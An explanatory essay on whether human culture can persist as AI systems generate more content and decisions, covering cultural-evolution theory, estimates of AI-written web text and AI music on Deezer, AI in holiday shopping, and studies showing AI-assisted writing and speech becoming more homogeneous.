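# Can human culture persist when AI systems produce most content and make most decisions?

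## What is cultural evolution, and what would count as human culture persisting?

Human culture consists of what people learn from one another, such as skills, beliefs, norms, values and art. For most of history, people did all the making, teaching and choosing that kept it going. AI systems now write texts, recommend videos, give advice and make some decisions, and they may come to do most of this work. Whether human culture could persist through that change depends partly on what counts as persisting and partly on how culture keeps going, which the study of cultural evolution tries to explain.

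Researchers in the field usually define culture as information that affects behavior and that individuals acquire from others. An older version, quoted in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, limits culture to what individuals "acquire from other members of their species". Under that definition, nothing a person learns from a chatbot is culture, at least until the person passes it on to somebody else. *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023), which much of the later work builds on, drops the species clause and counts learning from a machine as social learning. This broader definition is more useful here because it doesn't settle the question in advance.

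### Variation, transmission and selection

Cultural evolution is change in culture over time, and it involves variation, transmission and selection. Variation means that different versions of a practice, called cultural variants, exist side by side. Transmission happens when one individual learns a variant from another through social learning, which means observing others or what they have made. Selection happens when people adopt some variants more often than others.

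One example is the preparation of cassava, a root that feeds more than 800 million people. It contains compounds that release cyanide, and Indigenous peoples of the Amazon developed ways to remove them as they domesticated the plant, according to *Cyanide Content of Cassava Food Products Available in Australia*. A cook can peel the root, grate it, soak it and cook it. *Naturally Occurring Plant Food Toxicants and the Role of Food Processing Methods* reports that peeling removes about half the cyanide compounds. Grating breaks open the cells, which lets an enzyme in the root turn the compounds into a gas that escapes more easily during soaking.

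Each of these steps can be included or left out, so the variation consists of sixteen possible recipes. *The evolutionary accessibility of cultural fitness landscapes* uses the same four steps as a worked example and assumes that each one removes a fixed share of the cyanide present when it begins. If the shares are v₁, v₂, …, the fraction left at the end is (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…, so two steps that each remove half leave a quarter.

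Transmission happens when a girl learns the recipe by helping her aunt. She may cut the soaking short because nobody told her what it was for, and then her own children learn the shorter version. Selection happens when neighbors compare results, because a household whose food makes people dizzy or sick has a reason to adopt a neighbor's recipe. But selection can be slow to correct a mistake. Long exposure to cyanide can cause neurological disease, and a cook may never connect the illness with a step she left out years before.

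*A Novel Method to Analyze Social Transmission in Chronologically Sequenced Assemblages* (Isaksson, Funcke and colleagues, 2015) tests how much cooks inherit by comparing the ingredients in 192 recipes from seven northwestern European cookbooks, dating from about 1200 to 1999. If cooks learn mainly from the previous generation, each book should most resemble its neighbors in time. Overall the books showed clear continuity, and the choice of animal products followed the predicted order completely. Spices followed it less closely, as the researchers had expected of an ingredient prone to fashion. So did vegetables, which the researchers had expected to change slowly; they suspect a mix of fashion and new crops from the Americas. Seven books is a small sample, and the earliest were notes for cooks in aristocratic kitchens. Still, the result fits the view that people hand cooking down rather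 than reinvent it each generation. It also shows that some change has little to do with one variant being better than another.

Jansson (2026), in *The dynamics of cultural systems*, describes culture as a web of traits that depend on each other, as recipes depend on standard measures and cars on suburbs. When one trait changes, others may have to change too. If AI systems took over teaching people to cook, they might therefore disrupt family customs that nobody meant to automate.

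### Whom people copy

Learners often can't judge a variant on its merits, so they judge the people who use it. With a success bias, they copy whoever does best at the task. *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics* gives the example of copying the neighbor with the best yams. When success is hard to see, learners can fall back on prestige and copy whoever other people respect, watch or copy. This lets a newcomer use judgments that others have already made.

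Brand, Heap and colleagues (2020), in *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige*, tested whether people use prestige sensibly when choosing whom to copy. They put 269 online participants into groups of up to ten and gave them a 100-question quiz. Players could copy a group member's answer on any question, and a player's prestige was the number of times others had copied that player in the first round. In the second round, players favored using prestige to choose whom to copy if the first-round copiers had been able to see scores. They didn't favor it if the first-round copiers had seen only random ID numbers, which made the prestige count worthless, or if second-round players could see the scores themselves. Outside the laboratory, some studies of small-scale societies link respect to hunting skill, but another found no link between prestige and knowledge of plants.

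People also copy the majority. In the technical sense, conformity means being disproportionately likely to do so. If 70% of a group does something, a conformist learner has a more than 70% chance of doing it too. This tends to make each group uniform and keep groups different from each other. *Copy-the-majority of instances or individuals?* gives the conditions under which copying the majority works well: each person must be right more often than chance, and they must decide independently. The second condition is easily broken. If fifty neighbors all got their answer from the same chatbot, their agreement is no stronger evidence than the chatbot's answer alone.

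### Culture that accumulates

Some culture changes without getting better, as when first names drift in and out of use. Cumulative culture improves over generations until it goes beyond what one person could invent alone. In *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, Mesoudi and Thornton (2018) list four requirements: somebody changes a behavior, others learn the change socially, the change improves performance, and the cycle repeats so that improvements build on each other. This process is usually compared to a ratchet, a toothed wheel that turns one way and doesn't slip back.

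By this minimal standard, humans are not the only species with cumulative culture. In one experiment that Mesoudi and Thornton review, homing pigeons flew in pairs, and researchers repeatedly replaced the experienced bird with a naive one. After five "generations", the pairs flew shorter routes than birds that kept flying alone or with the same partner. But a flight path can only get so short, while much of human culture is open-ended because people combine inventions from different lines of development, put old ones to new uses and create new needs, as cars created a need for better tires.

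People can improve a technique without understanding why it works. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of laboratory studies, reports that performance can rise along a chain of learners who don't accurately understand the cause, so long as they copy the successful solutions. The cassava recipe could have developed gradually in this way. Teaching, language and larger groups also help performance rise. The effect of group size fits Henrich's influential model of how population size limits the skills a society can keep.

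"Better" is easier to define for a cutting tool or a detoxified root than for a song. Mesoudi and Thornton accept the attractiveness of art as a measure of performance, but *From Beethoven to Beyoncé* questions whether changing musical taste amounts to cumulative improvement. Any claim that human culture has stopped improving will therefore be easier to support for medicine than for music.

### Where machines enter the process

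Past upheavals often affected one part of cultural evolution. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *AI-driven Cultural Evolution* gives examples from late medieval Europe. Travelers' tales brought news of paper money (variation), the printing press made copying cheap and accurate (transmission), and the Black Death changed which skills and customs benefited commoners (selection). Brinkmann and colleagues argue that AI affects variation, transmission, and selection at once. They use the term machine culture for culture that machines generate or mediate.

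Recommender systems, the programs that rank posts and suggest products or people to follow, mostly act on transmission and selection. They change whom people meet and what they see without adding new variants, and their rules often resemble human learning biases. For example, ranking by popularity resembles copying the majority. The "who to follow" feature on the social network X most benefited accounts that were already the most popular. A person looking for a cassava recipe will probably watch one of the first few videos listed, and the ranking may favor the quickest recipe or the most entertaining cook.

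Chatbots affect cultural evolution mainly through transmission. A large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text, stores cultural information as a book does, but it can also answer questions and adapt an explanation to the learner, which is closer to what the aunt does. LLMs could therefore reduce the loss of knowledge between generations, but they could also increase it for communities that have left little text, because LLMs represent their languages poorly.

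AI systems that discover new strategies add variation. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five. It made one move that, by its own estimate, a human would have had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, rediscovered strategies that humans had already found, and found new ones.

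People select among machines too. They rate chatbot answers during training, pick one product over another, and sometimes prefer a human. Brinkmann and colleagues point out that readers may find a message from a machine more empathetic than one from a person, yet value it differently once they learn its source. They call their list of likely effects "tentative conjectures" and admit that nobody has a good way to separate the influence of algorithms from that of users' own choices. Their outline has still held up. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same scheme and describes AI as both a generator and a gatekeeper of culture.

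### Is this different from print?

Print and broadcasting changed culture enormously, but people still wrote the text and decided what to publish. The historian Yuval Noah Harari notes in *Artificial Intelligence*, a short essay for a bookseller, that Gutenberg's press could copy the Bible but couldn't write a new commentary on it. A chatbot can write the commentary, and a recommender system can choose who reads it.

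AI also carries culture differently from older tools. An index or a search engine points to a source that the reader can open and judge. An LLM produces an answer from patterns in its training text, which loses the link to individual sources. An encyclopedia has editors whose choices readers can dispute, while an LLM gives something closer to the statistically typical view. Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), who make both comparisons in *AI is (not) the new*, think that much of this follows from how the models work and that adding citations afterwards won't fix it. They acknowledge that some of the opacity may come from choices, such as keeping training data secret.

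Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, argue that the contrast with print is exaggerated. They group large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote. Shalizi (2025), a co-author, calls LLMs "a new form of information retrieval".

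This is a good description of a chatbot that recombines human writing. It fits AlphaGo Zero badly, because that program learned its strategies without human games, and Farrell and colleagues explicitly leave more agent-like systems out of their claim. The two kinds of system have become hard to separate. Brinkmann and colleagues noted in 2023 that developers were adding reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind AlphaGo, to generative models. James Evans, another of the four, now seems to accept some of both views. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) still treats AI as a cultural and social technology, but it describes the same model as both an instrument for reading culture and "a new actor rewriting it". AI needn't be an agent to put a culture at risk, since markets and bureaucracies changed how nearly everyone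 lives without being agents.

### Four senses of "persist"

People who worry whether human culture will persist can mean different things by "persist". The most modest sense is *practice*, which means that people still take part in their culture and enjoy it, whether or not a machine does it better. Brinkmann and colleagues compare this to running, which stayed popular as a sport after the car was invented.

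A stronger sense is *improvement*, meaning that human culture still produces new and better variants. If a society performed its inherited songs and cooked its inherited dishes but never added to either, it would keep its practices, but its culture would not persist in this sense.

*Steering* means that people still steer culture and that it serves them. It is the hardest sense to pin down, partly because a culture might serve people well without their having any say in it, and partly because human control was never complete. Mesoudi and Thornton note that cultural traits can spread even when they reduce people's reproductive success. Sahoo (2026) points out in *Memetic Capture* that practices tend to disappear when they ruin the communities that carry them. This has weakly limited harmful practices, but it may stop doing so if machines carry them instead. Sahoo also argues, without data,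 that people might not notice the loss, since culture shapes the wants by which they would judge it. That possibility makes contentment alone poor evidence of steering. Work on gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI replaces them in the roles that provided it, is largely about this sense.

The last of the four is *descent*, which means that something descended from human culture continues. People who think of machines as cultural heirs have this in mind, and it is the only one that could hold in a world without humans.

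Go shows how one of these can hold while another fails. The quality of professional players' decisions, as scored by a superhuman program, hardly changed between 1950 and 2016, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory. Players adopted some of its moves and also began to make moves that resembled neither AlphaGo's nor those of earlier humans. So practice and improvement have both held so far, with a machine's help. If players had only memorized the program's moves, the clubs could be just as full and the tournaments just as enjoyable, but nothing new in the game would come from people, so practice would hold and improvement would fail. Descent could hold only in part. If people gave up Go and copies of AlphaGo Zero kept playing, the board and the rules would survive, but none of the programs' strategies would have come from a human player.

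## How much of what people read, hear and decide already comes from AI?

In 2022 Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). That was far too high, at least for text. There is no single correct figure, because "how much comes from AI" can refer to three different shares.

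The production share is the part of new content that AI makes. The attention share is the part of people's reading, listening and watching that goes to such content. The decision share is the part of choices that AI makes or shapes. These shares can change separately. If a spam site publishes ten thousand machine-written cassava recipes and nobody opens them, the production share rises but the attention share doesn't. Production alone does little to a culture, because content that nobody encounters can't spread. If a cook asks a chatbot which of her aunt's recipes to make tonight, AI has shaped her decision even though it had no part in creating the dish.

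### Text on the web

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found that 10% of the English-language web pages they sampled from July 2026 showed signs of AI authorship. For the study, which the Pew Research Center published in August 2026, they drew 10,000 pages from each of 49 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, between January 2021 and July 2026. They scored each page from 0 (human) to 1 (AI) using Open Pangram, a program that looks for statistical patterns typical of AI text. They counted any page scoring 0.2 or more, so the 10% includes pages that a person wrote and AI substantially edited.

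Old pages lower that figure, because many of them predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Among pages with a later publication date, the share was 35%. If the detector flags 35% of newer pages and 1% of older ones, and roughly a quarter of the archive is new, the overall figure comes to about 10%. But only 10% to 15% of pages have a date, according to the Pew Research Center's account of its methods. Articles and blog posts usually have dates while home pages often don't, so 35% may be too high for new pages in general.

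AI text is also much more common on commercial sites than on educational or government ones. In early 2026, Bestvater and colleagues found signs of it on 9.4% of .com pages, 4.6% of .org pages, 1.0% of .edu pages and 0.8% of .gov pages. The .edu and .gov figures are hard to distinguish from zero because the detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, which people almost certainly wrote. The .gov figure also rests on about five flagged pages out of 669.

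Detectors also miss AI text. If p is the true share of AI pages, s the fraction of them the detector catches and e the fraction of human pages it wrongly flags, the flagged share is s·p + e·(1 − p). *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found that Open Pangram caught about 72% of fully AI-generated English text on one benchmark. With s = 0.72 and e = 0.01, a flagged share of 10% would mean a true share of nearly 13%.

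Yet Visokay and colleagues' own estimate is far higher. They scored 5.1 million pages in all languages, used a second detector on the English ones, and corrected for false positives and false negatives. They estimate that 24% of pages had AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026, and 32.8% of English-only pages. The English figure is more than three times the Pew figure, which came from the same archive a month earlier. Part of the gap arises because they left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text. They also seem to have set Open Pangram to flag more readily, since it flagged 4.5% of their English-only pages from before 2022, against about 1% in the Pew study. It isn't clear that these differences explain the whole gap.

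Their correction is also less reliable on pages that mix English with another language, which make up a quarter of the total. Open Pangram flagged 28.5% of such pages from before 2022, so most of its flags on them are probably false alarms, which the model then has to subtract. For English pages, the two studies can't support an estimate much more precise than between a tenth and a third.

An AI detector with an error rate that is tolerable across millions of pages still can't prove who wrote a particular text. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denies using AI.

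Estimates for new writing alone are higher. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled websites from the Internet Archive and found that about 35% of those published by mid-2025 were AI-generated or AI-assisted. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a study by the marketing agency Graphite, estimates that AI was the main author of 49.9% of new English articles in the first quarter of 2026. Graphite averaged the results of three detectors, each of which wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of articles from before ChatGPT.

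| Source | Sample | What counts as AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of all kinds and ages, July 2026 | Written or substantially edited by AI | 10% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages with at least 500 characters, August 2026 | Written or edited by AI | 24% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published websites, mid-2025 | AI-generated or AI-assisted | 35% |
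| Graphite | New English articles and listicles, early 2026 | Mainly AI-generated | 49.9% |

Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports* attributes most of the difference between estimates to which pages were sampled. Pew's sample includes forums and category pages, where people have little reason to use AI, while Graphite counted only articles.

The trends also appear to conflict, but they can both be right. Graphite's estimate of AI's share of new articles has stayed near 50% for five quarters, which Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) took as a sign that growth had leveled off. Visokay and colleagues found growth speeding up, from 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 to 8.1 points a year since. If AI keeps writing half of all new articles, its share of everything online will keep climbing toward half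 as new pages are added to old ones. People can also use AI to rewrite existing pages.

### Who reads it

AI text gets less attention than its share of pages would suggest. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) reports that a separate Graphite study found only 14% of the articles ranking in Google Search were AI-generated. Graphite suspects that publishers stopped expanding their use of AI because AI-generated articles do poorly in search, but it hasn't measured how much traffic those articles get.

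Visokay and colleagues used links as a stand-in for attention. They sorted sites by PageRank, which estimates how much time someone clicking links at random would spend on each site. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages from the roughly 900 sites with the highest PageRank, and on 27.5% of pages from the lowest-ranked group, which includes a Swedish rabbit breeder and a Louisville dog-walking service. The top group holds a few percent of pages but about 30% of the total PageRank. By a rough calculation from their numbers, weighting each group by PageRank instead of by number of pages would lower the overall share of pages with AI text from 24% to between 15% and 21%. Real readers don't click at random, so this is only a guide. The pattern looks similar in news. An audit they cite found AI use in about 9% of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025, mostly in small local outlets.

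All of these measures leave out text that AI writes for one reader, such as a chatbot's reply, which never enters a web archive. Bestvater and colleagues report that about half of US adults now use chatbots, 24% of them daily. Somebody who reads three web pages and ten chatbot replies in a day gets most of that reading from AI, even if people wrote all three pages. AI's share of the text people read is therefore probably higher than the web figures imply, at least for heavy chatbot users.

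### Music

Deezer, a French streaming service, publishes figures for both production and attention. It received about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in January 2025 and about 75,000 by April 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide. In July they passed half of daily uploads for the first time (Belfiore 2026, *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour*). By October there were nearly 90,000 a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days, according to a company announcement (Wendel 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*).

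These tracks get only 1% to 3% of plays, and Deezer judged up to 85% of those plays fraudulent in 2025, with bots playing the tracks to collect royalties. If 85% are fraudulent, genuine plays of AI tracks make up only 1.5 to 4.5 of every 1,000 plays. On peak days, AI's share of uploads is more than a hundred times its share of genuine listening.

The comparison is a little biased against AI tracks. Their share of plays is measured against decades of recorded music, while their share of uploads is measured only against other new tracks, many of which probably also get few listeners. Fraud also explains part of the gap, since someone who uploads tracks for bots to play doesn't need an audience.

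Deezer's numbers also depend on its policy of keeping the AI tracks it detects out of its automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists. It had removed more than 42 million by August 2026. A service that recommended them freely might see different numbers, and *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) provides some evidence for this. Of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists, while 74% of streaming users in a survey of eight countries thought they had none. One track in a large library may mean very little listening, but the findings do show that many people hear AI music without knowing it.

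Listeners' taste can't do much to protect human music if they can't tell it from AI music. In a 2025 survey for Deezer, 97% of people failed to tell two AI songs from one human song. People may still object to AI music once they know about it. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) describes a survey by the data company Luminate in which listeners' interest in AI music fell between May and November.

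### Recommending and deciding

AI recommends when a person must still approve an action, and decides when the action goes ahead without approval. In the 2026 holiday sales, more than half of Black Friday shoppers used AI to help them choose, but AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, placed only about one order in 6,150, or less than 0.02% (Manic, 2026, *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*).

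The larger figure counts shoppers, so a person who asked a chatbot about one gift out of ten counts as much as someone who asked about all ten. *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (The Agile Brand Guide, 2026) gives a narrower measure, which is that one in five shoppers began their shopping with AI that week. AI recommendations also don't always change what people buy. If people consult AI on half of their purchases and it changes one in ten of those choices, it alters 5% of all purchases.

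Sales data can't easily show how often that happens. In Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026), visits to US retail sites from AI services rose 91% in a year, and these visits ended in a purchase 72% more often than other visits. The chatbots may have persuaded people to buy, or people who clicked through from a chatbot may have already made up their minds.

Purchases by AI agents are growing very fast from almost nothing. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) counts only orders that the agent completes for the shopper, including payment. Forter screens online payments for fraud, and such orders on its network ran at 197 times the level of the previous year's peak season. If Manic's figure holds more widely, another 197-fold rise would bring agents to about 3% of orders. A lack of trust could slow this growth. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba,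 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for a shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions for them. People seem readier to accept AI's advice. In a Salesforce survey of 501 Australians, 78% trusted its recommendations, according to Dynamic Business' *Retailers using AI agents are seeing bigger baskets this Cyber Week*, though the sample is small and Salesforce sells AI agents to retailers.

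AI can also end up making decisions when it is only meant to recommend. Suppose an employer uses AI to rank 300 job applications and a recruiter reads the top ten. The recruiter officially decides whom to hire, but the program has in effect already rejected the other 290 applicants, because no person will read their applications. The same goes for results on a search engine's second page.

Deezer's managers chose the rule that AI tracks shouldn't appear in recommendations. Nobody there could have listened to 42 million tracks to apply it, so a machine filter made nearly all the decisions about individual tracks. AI's share of the decisions therefore depends on whether we count rules or tracks.

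### Where "most" is already true

AI already makes most of the new tracks that reach Deezer on peak days and writes about half of new English-language articles. It doesn't yet account for most pages on the web. If its share kept growing linearly at the recent rate that Visokay and colleagues measured, it would pass half of English-only pages in early 2028 and half of all web pages in late 2029. The plateau that Graphite found is a reason to doubt that growth will stay linear.

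AI doesn't produce most of the music people listen to on Deezer or most of the articles that appear in Google's results, though it may produce most of what people who rely heavily on chatbots read each day.

People still make the final decision in the overwhelming majority of purchases, even if AI has influenced many of their choices. But programs decide, case by case, which songs a streaming service suggests and which pages a search engine lists first, and they did so before chatbots existed. The premise that machines make most decisions is therefore closest to true for decisions about what people get to see.

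## Does AI make people write, speak and think more alike?

In most experiments so far, people writing with an AI system have produced more similar texts than people writing on their own. This is a form of homogenization, a fall in the variety of what a population says, makes or thinks. The effect is strongest when AI does most of the writing. But in one large experiment, people who saw many AI ideas came up with a wider range of ideas than people who saw only human ones.

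### Why LLMs favor common answers

An LLM learns by predicting the next word in a huge amount of human text. *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) argues that this training favors frequent patterns and smooths over rare ones. Prediction alone doesn't have to reduce variety, though. If 60% of writers compare time to a river and 1% compare it to a pickpocket, a perfect predictor would still produce the pickpocket 1% of the time. Some variety is lost when the LLM selects words from its predictions. One common setting limits it to the most likely words that together have a 90% chance of coming next, which usually excludes the pickpocket.

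Developers then have people compare answers, and tune the model to produce the kind they prefer. If 60% of raters like happy endings, a model tuned only to get the best average rating would write happy endings every time. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from 25 people on each example in a large set of AI answers. Programs that score answers, including the kind developers use in tuning, matched human ratings less well when people's tastes differed.

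A newspaper editor who likes short sentences affects one newspaper, but a few LLMs help hundreds of millions of people write, so their style can influence far more writing. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) models the effect of a shared LLM with a formula. Each writer's style settles at (1 − λ)r + λq, where r is the style the writer would prefer, q is the AI's style, and λ is the pressure to conform, from 0 to 1. Suppose one writer likes to end 10% of sentences with an exclamation mark, another 2%, and the AI 4%. If λ is 0.5, the writers end up at 7% and 3%, so the gap between them shrinks from eight percentage points to four, and it would disappear if λ were 1.

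In this model, people may conform more than is good for the group. A writer benefits from clear, conventional prose but doesn't account for what readers and other writers lose when everyone sounds the same. AI models that adapt to each writer can keep styles distinct. Thejaswi and colleagues tested this only on simulated writers, so the formula shows how homogenization could work, but the tests don't establish how large λ is in real life.

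### How researchers measure variety

Researchers can measure variety in style by scoring each text on a feature such as complexity and seeing how widely the scores vary. Measuring variety in ideas is harder. Researchers usually convert each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Two texts with the same meaning have a similarity close to 1, and unrelated texts usually score much lower. To calculate the diversity of a collection, researchers subtract the similarity of each pair of texts from 1 and average the results.

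In the simplest version, two texts have a similarity of 1 if they express the same idea and 0 otherwise. Diversity is then the chance that two texts picked at random express different ideas. If 80% of a class compares time to a river and 20% to a thief, that chance is 1 − 0.8² − 0.2² = 0.32. With an even split, it would be 0.5.

Embeddings are harder to interpret because they reflect wording as well as ideas. If an AI system retells one plot ten times in different words, the stories can look more varied than they are.

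### Rewriting narrows style more than meaning

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) analyzed more than 880,000 texts. It first followed creative stories on Reddit, local news articles and computer science abstracts from 2018 on. In all three, writing complexity varied less after the release of ChatGPT. The timing alone doesn't prove that AI was responsible, and the variation among abstracts was already shrinking before ChatGPT, though it shrank faster afterwards. For the stories and abstracts, but not the news articles, the share of AI-written text in earlier months also helped to predict how much complexity varied later.

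The rewriting experiment is better evidence of cause and effect. In it, three LLMs (GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro) polished or rephrased human texts from before ChatGPT. The researchers report that variation in writing complexity fell by 21% to 50%. There were exceptions, such as a rise of about 23% when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts.

The rewrites mostly kept the original meaning. In 87% of cases, the original and rewritten text had a similarity score above 0.95. This makes sense because people had already supplied the ideas. If a cook asks a chatbot to tidy up her aunt's cassava recipe, the dish will probably stay the same, but the wording may no longer sound like her aunt's.

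Style also carries information about the writer. Programs that guess writers' traits from their texts did about six percentage points worse on the rewritten versions. For age, accuracy fell from 0.35 to 0.26, close to the 0.24 that random guessing scored. The programs also more often took the writers for older people, men and Democrats, so the texts didn't converge on a neutral middle.

The experiment shows that AI rewriting can narrow style, but all three LLMs are now old, and newer models may narrow it more or less.

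### Whose style people move toward

Unlike polishing, autocomplete offers words while a person is still deciding what to say, so it can change the content as well as the wording. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write short texts in English about their favorite food, celebrity and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Some, chosen at random, got suggestions from the LLM GPT-4o as they typed.

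The Indians who got AI suggestions wrote more like Americans than the Indians without them did. For instance, they chose Western foods more often and described Indian food and festivals more as an outsider would. The suggestions also raised the Americans' productivity more than the Indians', presumably because the Americans had to correct them less.

The four groups had only 24 to 36 people each, and the writers couldn't tell the tool what style they wanted. Chatbot users can, but that may not solve the problem. According to Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, LLMs asked to write as a member of a particular group often produce an outsider's stereotype of it. A study of one country can easily miss this kind of convergence, because Indian writers could still differ plenty from each other while Indian and American writing became more alike.

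### Speech

People can paste a chatbot's words into an essay without starting to use those words themselves, so speech is a better test of whether AI has changed how they express themselves. In *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024) reported an early sign of such a change. They analysed more than 1,000 talks at machine learning conferences and found that words typical of LLMs, such as "significant", had become more common. But many conference speakers read from notes that AI could have helped to write.

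Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, got around this by using podcasts. They transcribed more than 900,000 episodes and kept only those that sounded unscripted, which left 737,083 hours of conversation. They looked at words that ChatGPT used much more than people did, especially "delve". They estimated how common "delve" would have been without ChatGPT from a blend of other words that ChatGPT didn't overuse and whose use had previously risen and fallen with that of "delve".

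Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in science and technology podcasts about 44% more often than expected. Its use rose by about 30% in education and business podcasts, although the education result was only borderline significant. In sports podcasts, its use fell slightly. Of the 36 words most characteristic of ChatGPT, 28 became more common, and the increase was clear for 13 of them.

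An experiment with 496 people suggests how this happens. They played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that always used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other word 23%. Only 15 people had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary. The effect was about as large as in studies of people talking to each other, but a chatbot can talk to far more people than any person can.

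People can pick up new words without becoming more alike. Words that ChatGPT avoids did not become rarer in the podcasts, so people's vocabulary changed without clearly shrinking. The change was also partly temporary. "Delve" became less common after mid-2024, ending up 15% below its expected level in science and technology podcasts and 35% below in a sample of podcasts on all topics. By then it was known as a sign of AI writing, and newer GPT models used it less. Other words, such as "meticulous" and "showcase", have stayed popular. People may drop a habit once they connect it with AI, but most of the habits they pick up will never be as widely recognized as "delve".

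### Better stories, but more alike

Much of the later work starts from an early finding by Doshi and Hauser (2024). According to the review *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026), they found that readers rated stories written with AI help as more creative, but the stories were also more similar to each other. Each writer had a reason to use AI even though it made the collection less varied. The review describes two other 2024 studies with similar results. In one, each human essay added roughly two to eight times more to the variety of a collection than an essay by GPT-4. In the other, people who brainstormed with ChatGPT came up with ideas that clustered together.

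*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an October 2026 experiment on which part of the writing process people should keep. In it, 333 people and the LLM GPT-4 Turbo produced short stories in chains. One contributor planned the story, the next wrote it, and others then reviewed and revised it twice. Separate raters scored the stories' creativity from 1 to 7.

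Stories made entirely by AI scored higher for creativity than stories made entirely by people (5.10 against 4.35), but they were much less diverse (0.19 against 0.53). Given the same prompt, two AI chains both produced stories about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for losing his daughter. One human chain wrote about an AI waking happily to its first experiences, and another wrote about scientists who feared an AI would wake.

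The researchers then gave people a single job in chains that AI otherwise handled.

| The person's job | Diversity of the final stories | What happened to the person's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | 0.36 | AI kept most of the plan's ideas and elaborated on them |
| Write | 0.28 | The person started from an AI plan, and AI revised the text afterwards |
| Review | 0.21 | AI mostly didn't take the advice |
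| Revise | 0.40 | The person had the last word |

Human reviewing added almost no variety to the stories, though reviewing is the job people often keep when they hand over work to AI. Human planning and revising added the most, but neither came close to matching the variety of the all-human stories. The difference seems to come from how people and AI edit. People more often cut or transformed parts of the story, while AI mainly reworded and extended what was there. This probably explains why the all-AI stories became slightly more diverse with each revision even though their plots hardly changed.

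Li and colleagues recommend that people do the planning, because stories that people revised got lower creativity ratings (4.54 on average). But with only about 24 chains for each arrangement, the differences in creativity between the four jobs weren't statistically significant. People also revised each story twice but planned it only once, which may have given revising an advantage in diversity, and the study used GPT-4 Turbo, another old model. Still, the basic result, that ideas people contribute at the start can survive a lot of AI polishing, is plausible. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) favors a similar division, with people coming up with ideas in their native languages and AI refining them.

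### Do different models give different answers?

Using different AI models may not preserve much variety, because the models give similar answers to open-ended requests. Jiang and colleagues put 100 such requests to more than 70 models, 50 times each. Answers from the same model were very repetitive, and answers from different models were also similar, with average similarity scores between 0.71 and 0.82. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a line of iPhone cases. Most models chose a river when asked for a metaphor about time.

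But Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that two answers to the same question will always share a topic and some vocabulary, even when their ideas differ. Jiang and colleagues had compared their similarity scores with those of answers to unrelated questions, which score only about 0.1. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers that gave different ideas in response to the same question, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence.

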